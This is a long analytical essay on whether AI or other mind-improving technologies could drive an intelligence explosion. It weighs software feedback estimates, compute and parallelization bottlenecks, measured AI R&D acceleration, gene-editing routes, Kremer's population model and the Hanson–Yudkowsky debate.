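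A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover. Some software improvements help much only when computing power is plentiful. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips, and in a software explosion the supply of chips would be roughly fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. Under this formula, better algorithms raise capability only until their quality matches the computing power. After that, they add nothing until developers get more chips.

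The true value of r might also be higher than the estimates suggest, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training and treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. Experiments took most of the rest. If a software explosion multiplied the number of AI researchers by a thousand on the same chips, each would have at most a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

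Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. As software improves, the same chips could run more experiments and train new models faster, so progress could keep accelerating.

Whether this works depends on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn enough from small models, each improvement in efficiency lets them run more useful experiments, as Forethought argues. But suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least, say, a hundredth the size of the largest training run. An improvement that makes experiments twice as efficient also makes the largest run twice as powerful, so researchers need experiments twice as big and can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software explosion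 would be impossible in that case.

Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence is mixed on which case applies. Researchers already use very small training runs to predict how larger ones will turn out, and AI might get better at this. But a small test would have made the transformer look much less valuable than it is. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the number of staff and amount of computing power that research teams get, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

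### More researchers or faster ones

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to the standard growth equation. In the equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat the process several times.

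AI research has the same limitation. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. This technology limits how many researchers can contribute at any moment, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

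In Trammell's model, what happens after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard equation is still right.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

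An r below 1 still rules out a software explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to use them, so past data contain little information about what would happen with 20 million researchers.

AI researchers have some advantages over people. New copies start with everything the original knows, so they need no training, and they can share code and records of experiments directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time rise in the ceiling. Individual AI researchers may also get smarter, which does not make coordination harder. But copies of one model currently tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

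Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, and the objection mainly weakens forecasts of when that would happen. It also restores part of the case for hardware, because Trammell's ceiling limits the number of researchers, while the researchers in Yudkowsky's series became faster, not more numerous. Efficient software can speed up a single researcher to some extent, but much of its advantage comes from running more copies.

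### The core feedback loop

These objections make it hard to predict what full automation would do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much an improvement in AI improves the next generation of AI, a narrower question that present-day data can help to answer.

Their model has three steps. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each step has a strength, which is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the three strengths multiplied together exceed 1:

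(efficiency gained from research) × (capability gained from efficiency) × (research effort gained from capability) > 1

The first term is r. The simple equation for fully automated research assumes that the other two terms together equal 1, because doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers. While people still do part of the research, economists have to measure those two terms.

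Cunningham and colleagues set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They base the second on the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To reach the threshold, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which works out to about 15% per point.

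The observed figure of 9% a point comes from a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude, the company's AI, made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency adds a little under 50% to research effort, about half the increase the loop needs.

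Neither percentage is firm. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to human work, only one of the inputs to research. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year. With that number and the same growth in research inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the reported gain. Research inputs may have been growing faster too, though. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It is reasonable to conclude that AI is still below the threshold, but different published inputs would reverse that conclusion.

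The model also allows for a spurt that soon ends. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's share to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a program can quickly check the result, without improving as much at work that is harder to check. Progress in algorithms could then accelerate and still fall well short of the general rise in intelligence that Good had in mind.

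### How much AI speeds up research now

The largest reported gains are in coding. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and that a typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company concedes the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement", as Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* reports.

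Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests reasons why so much extra code might produce much less extra research (METR, 2026). AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person for the same purpose. It also makes some low-priority code so easy to produce that researchers now write code they would otherwise have skipped, which Kwa supposes might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as the rest. Some researchers may also write this code simply because they enjoy it.

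Measures of whole tasks show smaller gains. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research labour. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power. The company warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures.

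OpenAI's November update reported a 46% success rate on delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such internal data with forecasts based on benchmarks. The length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times as long in the forecasts as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Benchmarks therefore seem to exaggerate how much of a researcher's ordinary work AI can do alone.

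Making researchers more productive does not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because experiments still need chips. Experts disagree widely about how much more productive researchers would have to be for progress to double. Kwa guesses about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5. Anthropic, whose staff had reported a fourfold gain, said it would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40.

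The most direct evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

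Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make a continuing acceleration more likely. The public models alone could fit a single jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI made its progress about 1.7 times as fast. That effect is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that a doubling would need a fortyfold gain in productivity, unless its researchers had become far more productive since the spring. It fits the estimates of Kwa and Redwood Research better.

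This is good evidence that AI now speeds up progress in AI, and not just coding. It is weaker evidence that the software loop can accelerate by itself, because METR measured progress from all sources, including more training on more chips, and because a large boost is possible even when r is below 1. Data on bottlenecks would help distinguish a boost from a self-sustaining loop, but Anthropic had METR remove its analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, along with most of the other evidence METR had found most informative.

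## The case that any technology that improves minds will do

The chip loop and the software loop both rely on machines, but on a broader view, machines are only one way to create such a feedback loop. People invent things by thinking, so a technology that helps them think better also helps them invent its successor.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, makes this argument without relying on AI. He claims that intelligence has always been the source of technology, and he argues that if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest people alive, it "closes the loop". His example is the brain-computer interface, which connects a brain directly to a computer. People made smarter by these interfaces would probably use their new ability to design better ones. On his website, he likewise describes AI as "one of the technologies" that could break the upper limit on intelligence.

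He separates this core claim, which covers any technology that improves minds, from a stronger one. In the stronger version, the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress speeds up from the pace of neurons to the pace of transistors. Edited or wired brains would still think at the pace of neurons, so the strong claim, as he words it, needs the loop to move into machines at some point.

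### Routes to smarter minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human intellect itself. He thought that using computers to extend human thinking, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely easier than building AI from scratch, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved."

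Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware. In a note he added ten years later, he said that the biological route does too, "although in an indirect way" (printed in the version of the essay in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge 2013). So even the writer with the longest list thought every route needed better computers. In a later talk, he remarked that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs", and he no longer listed biology as a separate route (*The Technological Singularity*, Vinge 2010).

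In the same talk, Vinge called the range of projects one of the strongest arguments that a singularity is likely. It is a good argument that an explosion could start, since one route may succeed where the others fail, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular route would keep going after producing its first smarter mind.

Pearce gives the fullest biological version. He concedes that editing embryos would be slow, with gains building up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years as each generation designed the next. He therefore relies on adults editing their own genes. They would use narrow AI (AI built for limited tasks) to simulate a set of edits, adjust them and simulate again. Smarter AI would give them more opportunities to improve themselves, in "a positive feedback loop of mutual enhancement". Only a few people would need to understand the genetic code in detail, because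 the rest could use high-level editing tools.

Pearce also concedes that controlled trials of such edits would take decades and might be impossible, since nearly everyone is genetically unique. He expects people to experiment on themselves instead, which avoids the delay. But someone who changes fifty genes and feels sharper cannot easily tell which changes helped, or whether any did, and the next round of editing depends on knowing that.

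In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that smarter people and smarter machines "will inevitably intersect". People with better minds would invent better machine learning, and use it to learn more about how DNA affects ability, which would lead to still better minds. Hsu used machine learning to predict traits from genomes, and expected the method to improve suddenly once it had data from about a million people. He estimated, very roughly, that improving all the thousands of genetic variants that affect cognitive ability would raise it by 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000.

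Hsu argued in part that AI might be too hard for people without genetic enhancement. A handful of geniuses such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann led the computer revolution, and he found it hard to imagine anyone improving neural networks systematically without understanding them better. Developers have since improved them enormously with only a partial understanding of how they work. Hsu's loop may still be possible, but machines have so far improved without help from genetically enhanced people.

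### The argument in steps

All of these writers rely on something like the following argument:

1. Minds create technology, including any technology that improves minds.
2. Some technology can produce minds abler than the ones that created it.
3. Abler minds can improve that technology further.
4. The improved technology makes minds abler again, and each round brings enough improvement to keep the process going.
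5. Ability therefore explodes, whichever technology started the process.

The argument depends most on step 4, which requires a technology that its own products can improve again and again. Being improvable isn't enough, since almost any technology is.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, gives an example of a feedback loop that falls short of an explosion. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed gives it time to find more improvements. Each improvement leads to another only a fifth as large, so the second version is 24% faster than the original, the third is 24.8% faster, and the series levels off at 25%.

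If each improvement leads to k times as much further improvement, the whole series adds up to 1/(1 − k) times the first gain. With k at 0.2, as in the compiler, the total is 1.25 times the first gain. With k at 0.9 it is ten times, which is a lot but still finite. Only when k reaches 1 does the series stop levelling off. (The growth equation is more forgiving, since progress below its threshold slows down without ever stopping. Yudkowsky's series counts only the improvements that earlier improvements cause.)

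A system can even rewrite its own rules for improving itself and still stop improving. EURISKO, an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, used rules of thumb to solve problems, and it could revise both those rules and the rules for revising them. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then it stopped finding improvements, even though Lenat had been helping by weeding out bad rules.

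Tools for people also often fall short because the hard part of the work happens in the brain, which the tools do not improve. Yudkowsky's *Engelbart* illustrates this with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted a team to build computer tools that would make the team better at building tools. Suppose he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter. A tool he expected to make writers 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive. Yudkowsky remarks in *Recursion, Magic* that things might have been very different if each click of the mouse had instead raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

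One reader asked why only changes to "our mental architecture" should count as recursive, when many inventions widen the range of things people can improve. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that what matters is "reinvestable improvement", the kind that goes into tools for making still better tools. A technology could meet that criterion without changing anyone's brain. One that made people cleverer would fail to meet it if those people did little to improve the technology.

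### Which methods can keep going

Chalmers's test for the crucial step is whether a method of creating intelligence is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it and that the improved method yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Chalmers notes that better sex does not mean that "our babies will be geniuses", though genetic engineering might change this.

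Someone must still be able to extend an extendible method, so Chalmers adds a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. This is a series with k = 0.5, and the gains compound to about 21%.

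He finds the thesis fairly plausible anyway, because small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that the difference between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This example shows how much one exceptional mind can achieve, but not that the next gain in ability would be as easy to get as the last, which the loop requires.

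A technology therefore has to meet two conditions. Improving it must keep producing abler minds, and those minds must speed up its improvement. Drugs do badly on the first. Pearce dismisses them because they are short-acting and their benefits don't accumulate. That objection isn't quite decisive, because the recipe for a drug lasts and a chemist can take another dose. The bigger problem is that a drug adjusts a brain without rebuilding it, so there is little reason to expect a long series of ever better drugs. Chemists have used caffeine for centuries and still haven't found a drug that makes them much better at discovering other drugs.

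Whether a brain-computer interface could drive an intelligence explosion depends on what it changes. In 1993, Vinge thought that a link carrying even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, and that one connected to the optic nerve might carry about a million. Adding a new fast channel to the brain would be much harder, and he suggested that it might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was forming. More bandwidth also wouldn't necessarily improve thinking. Yudkowsky doubted that any sensory input could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and thought this would very probably require rewiring the brain directly. That counts against his own example from the year before, unless the interface does the rewiring instead of only moving information faster.

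Gene editing does better on the first condition, at least for a while. If thousands of variants each have a small effect, as Hsu argues, editors have a long list of improvements to make. The list is finite, though, and edits can have side effects. Pearce describes mice that learned better with extra copies of one gene but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who made the same change might want a second edit to reduce the sensitivity, and so on. Once the useful variants ran out, editors would have to design new biology, such as the new chromosomes and larger skulls Pearce imagines.

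Gene editing is weaker than AI on the second condition because the people it enhances can choose their own work. One commenter on *Recursion, Magic* pointed out that office workers, unlike the neutrons in a nuclear reactor, can choose what they do next. An AI company can put every copy of a new model to work on AI research, but a genetically enhanced child may prefer music, and only the ability that goes into genetics or computing counts towards k.

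Brain emulation means running a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, better emulation doesn't produce more intelligence, because a perfect emulation of an average person would be no more intelligent than that person. But researchers could run emulations on faster hardware, study them and alter them, so he thinks emulation might lead to an extendible method.

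Strictly applied, the first condition excludes faster chips, the textbook example, because Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. In his later notes, Vinge proposed a half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Developers today do get more capable AI by using more computing power to train larger models, but the method they are extending is machine learning, and chips are one of its inputs.

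Chips meet the second condition better than Yudkowsky had guessed. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel engineer estimated that the company would complete design cycles hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily chip designers relied on physical simulations. But the engineer assumed that the extra computing power would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes at all, because so much of that work involves physical experiments.

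Software is the technology most likely to meet both. Chalmers thought that AI made by direct programming, machine learning or artificial evolution would probably be extendible, since people can improve almost every program. Machine learning has proved extendible since 2010. AI also now does part of the work of improving AI, though perhaps not enough to pass the threshold. EURISKO and the compiler were software too, so only particular software methods have this advantage.

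### More minds or better minds

The textbook example, AI designing faster computers, fails a test that gene editing partly passes, because the test concerns intelligence, whereas the hardware loop needs only more research to get done. Ord's term "labour explosion" fits faster chips and more efficient software well, but not a technology whose purpose is to produce better thinkers.

Labour is also easier to count than intelligence. Ord points out that the choice of scale can change how progress in intelligence looks. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Chalmers admits that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions.

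We can learn little from Hsu's IQ of 1,000. IQ scores place people relative to the rest of the population, with 15 points to each standard deviation, and nobody has ever been anywhere near 100 standard deviations from the average. Hsu himself says we can't imagine what someone with that score could do. To assess the feedback loop, we would need to know how much faster such a person would improve genetics or computers, which IQ doesn't measure.

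But more labour may not be enough. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight". Ord likewise doubts that even unlimited computing power would make AI good at work that no program can check. If so, a labour explosion could end with AI still worse than people at some things.

Biology can supply only a limited number of better minds. A company can copy a better model, whereas every enhanced person has to be born or treated separately and then educated. Vinge noted in 2010 that the human side of any partnership with machines is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

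Suppose genetic enhancement produced 10,000 researchers, each worth ten ordinary ones. In the standard growth equation they would count as 100,000 researchers, compared with Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million for a single AI company. If the equation is right, the enhanced group would hardly matter. But Tadepalli argues that for some problems no number of ordinary researchers is enough. If so, the 10,000 might be worth more than the 20 million, provided that those were the problems holding up progress and that better AI could not solve them first.

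The enhanced researchers could also work on something other than genetics. Chalmers expects biological brains to reach limits of speed, and perhaps of design, that other systems would not have, so he thinks enhancement that keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage" of an intelligence explosion. At some point people would either replace that core or design entirely new systems. A technology that improves human minds could therefore start an explosion, but Chalmers would expect its later stages to depend on machines.

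## The case that the loop is the whole economy

No technology in the previous sections improves itself unaided. A chip factory needs lenses, chemicals, electricity and engineers, and all of these depend on other industries. On a broader view, the feedback loop runs through these industries together, so no single machine or field can be the model case.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that people have always built their newest tools with the best tools they already had. A machine that helps design its successor continues that pattern. Engineers in almost every field already depend on programs that do calculations no person could do, so superhuman abilities already help produce new ones, and the result has been continued growth without an explosion.

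Vinding takes an example from a 2010 essay by Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers that get faster with each generation of chips, yet the company's growth had slowed as it got larger. Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were also still rising, but at falling percentage rates. Naam concluded that positive feedback tends to meet negative feedback that slows it. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company's sales can slow when it runs out of new customers, and transistor counts kept doubling about every two years while Intel's growth slowed. Faster computers also did not make Intel's human engineers think any faster.

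Vinding has a better argument about bottlenecks. Suppose a million times as many agents began working on software. A shortage of programmers would no longer limit progress, but chip production and energy soon would, and producing more of both requires advancing the whole economy. Whether intelligence can grow explosively therefore depends on whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but sees recent trends in growth and hardware as reasons to doubt that it will again.

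A supporter of the software loop can answer that this argument depends on what "soon" means. If Forethought is right that software could improve by about twelve powers of ten on existing chips, a great deal could happen before the rest of the economy mattered.

### Hanson's storms and Kurzweil's curve

Hanson gave the economist's version of this view in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the debate with later additions ("foom" is slang for an AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable).

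Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to help improve the second. These links can form cycles where A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A (Davidson and colleagues later built a formal model of such networks). When a cycle is short and its links are strong, its tools improve together quickly, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he counts at most three in human history that permanently changed how fast the world economy grows: the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

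Hanson then imagines a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of such tools in secret until it can take over most industries, and asks what would persuade an investor to believe it. The nearest real case he knows is Engelbart's team, which showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 but lost most of its funding within a few years. Yudkowsky explained this by saying that Engelbart's tools left the brain unchanged. Hanson argued instead that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

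Hanson still expects an enormous change. He thinks the most likely cause is emulating human brains, because anyone with a computer could then turn it into a skilled worker. He estimated in 2008, from the timing of earlier jumps in growth, that the next one would leave the economy doubling every week to month, rather than roughly every fifteen years as now. But he expects many firms to share in the growth. The leading emulation project would be perhaps a year ahead of its rivals, and might earn trillions of dollars without taking over the world.

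Kurzweil also places the loop in technology as a whole, but expects a smoother path. In a 1999 book and a 2001 essay, he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which the rate of change in evolutionary systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially. He argued that whenever one technology nears its limits, people invent another that continues the trend. He predicted that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, with a singularity around 2045.

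His model resembles Moravec's. Let W be the world's knowledge about building computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys, and N the amount people spend on computing. Computing power per dollar rises in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people buy:

V = a·W

dW/dt = b·N·V

Here a and b are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives knowledge a growth rate of a·b·N. If spending is constant, growth is exponential. Kurzweil assumes that spending also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Ord points out that this double exponential growth eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

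All of the acceleration in Kurzweil's model thus comes from rising spending, which the model assumes and doesn't explain. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy for long, so the acceleration can last only if the economy speeds up too. Hanson describes how that might happen, in rare jumps separated by long stretches of steady growth, but Vinding doubts that it will.

### More people, more ideas

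The best historical evidence for an economy-wide loop concerns population. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that for most of history, population and technology each made the other grow. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins 2013) explains the model's two assumptions. The first is that a larger population has more ideas, and everyone can benefit from each one because using an idea doesn't use it up. The second, which comes from Thomas Malthus, is that the population grows until it reaches the limit that its technology can feed. Malthus thought that population growth would soon cancel out any rise in income.

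In the simplest version, let P be the population and A the level of technology. Technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people who might have ideas, so (dA/dt)/A = g·P, where g is a constant. Population keeps pace with technology, so it grows at the same rate:

dP/dt = g·P²

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before and growth is hyperbolic, as in Yudkowsky's series for faster computers. But the researchers in Kremer's model are farmers who think no faster or better than their grandparents did. The simple version of the model assumes that ideas never get harder to find. With diminishing returns, growth is slower but still hyperbolic as long as λ is larger than β.

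Kremer found that the growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to its size for most of history. He also compared places that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in the Old World, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The model predicts this order, but there are only a handful of such places, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

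Anyone can check the main result roughly with the population figures in DeLong (1998), *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*:

| Period | Population, in millions | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% |
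| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% |

Between the first millennium and the first half of the twentieth century, the typical population rose about tenfold and its growth rate about fifteenfold, so the growth rate was fairly close to proportional to population. Earlier figures fit this pattern badly. In the millennium before AD 1, population grew nearly three times as fast as in the millennium after, even though it was less than half as large.

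### What later work did to Kremer's result

The oldest world population figures, such as those for 1000 BC, are historians' estimates, and later series do not always provide a separate check. DeLong took his population data from Kremer and, in one version of his GDP series, also estimated early incomes from population growth. An acceleration in his world GDP therefore partly repeats the acceleration in Kremer's data, so the two are not independent evidence.

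The evidence is stronger for the Malthusian half of the loop. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries before industrialisation and found that better land and technology led to denser populations but not to clearly higher incomes.

But population may not explain the timing of the take-off. The model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a steep rise. More people still produce more ideas in this model, but the most important cause of the take-off is that inventors begin to receive a larger share of the economy's output.

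The shape of the curve is also disputed. *The population-technology dynamic*, on the website Athenarium, reads Kremer as describing a slow and haphazard build-up in which the take-off was always approaching. Hanson sees several separate periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last. The difference matters for forecasting because on a hyperbolic curve, as in Kremer's model, the economy's own growth brings the next speed-up, whereas each of Hanson's jumps needed something new. Three jumps and a few rough population estimates are not enough evidence to decide between the two views.

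The loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. World population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s, when there were a little over three billion people. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, today's eight billion would be growing by about 5% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%. A larger population can still produce more ideas, but people now spend the extra income on things other than more children.

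AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include loops in which better AI raises output, and the extra output funds more chips and data, which improve AI further. An AI company that spends its revenue on chips can run more AI researchers, much as a farming society with better crops could feed more people.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. Hanson's emulations make the economy grow faster by multiplying workers of human ability, but none are smarter than the smartest people alive. The same is true of Kremer's farmers. All the growth in the historical record came from brains of roughly constant design, so the record cannot show what happens when researchers use their gains to improve their own design.

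Yudkowsky borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas to explain why old trends might not last. For years, inflation had tended to be higher when unemployment was lower. When the US central bank accepted more inflation to try to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the pattern shifted. Yudkowsky thinks growth curves produced by human researchers could shift in the same way once the researchers change.

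Yudkowsky also complains that everyone picks a different precedent. Kurzweil compares the future to Moore's law, and Hanson compares it to farming and industry. An online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", a category with a success rate of 0%. Each precedent leads to a different forecast, and Yudkowsky sees no way to settle such a dispute except by arguing about causes.

He therefore compares three outcomes by k, the quantity from the compiler example, which is how much further improvement each improvement causes. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 and progress gradually stops. In a "combustion", which is roughly his reading of Hanson's view, k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", k is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains almost at once.

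The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, illustrates why the speed of reinvestment matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late, so it took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced that ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An economy reinvests through factories and schools, whereas Yudkowsky imagines an AI rewriting its own code.

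Hanson replied in 2013 that AI redesigning itself would be a new factor in growth, but that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years and the growth rate has jumped only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a jump unless there was a particular reason to expect it. He wanted that reason to come from growth economics, where researchers have tested their concepts on many cases, rather than from concepts Yudkowsky had made up for the purpose. When Yudkowsky objected that the emulation model left out smarter and faster minds, Hanson answered that modelers usually have to leave out important factors, and that doing so does not imply the factors are negligible.

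Hanson's count is a good reason not to expect a jump from every new technology. It is weaker evidence about AI, because none of the earlier factors let a researcher's output change how the researcher thinks. Economists have since begun to do what Hanson asked. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which comes from growth economics, whether AI progress accelerates depends on measurable quantities rather than on which precedent seems most apt.

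### One project or the whole field

An intelligence explosion could happen inside a single project or across many. Yudkowsky calls these local and distributed explosions, and argues that which one happens depends on how easily improvements spread. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import better brains from early humans, so they fell further behind.

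In his most local case, the few leading projects keep their research secret, and their AIs are so different that an improvement to one is useless to the others. In the most distributed case, there are many similar AIs, and a developer gains more by selling an improvement than by hiding it. No AI can then explode alone, because most of its progress comes from outside. Yudkowsky had made the same point during the debate with the example of a company that produces 1% of the progress it uses. If the company's own work improves by 50%, its total progress rises by only 0.5%.

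A small lead can grow large if the leader's advances do not leak to rivals. In the earlier example, r is 2 and the equation reaches infinity after 41 months. If a rival follows the same curve three months behind, the leader's AI is only 1.16 times as efficient as the rival's at the start. It is 4 times as efficient when the leader is three months from the 41-month point, and 16 times as efficient when the leader is one month from it. If r were 1, the leader's AI would be 1.19 times as efficient throughout. Ord warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

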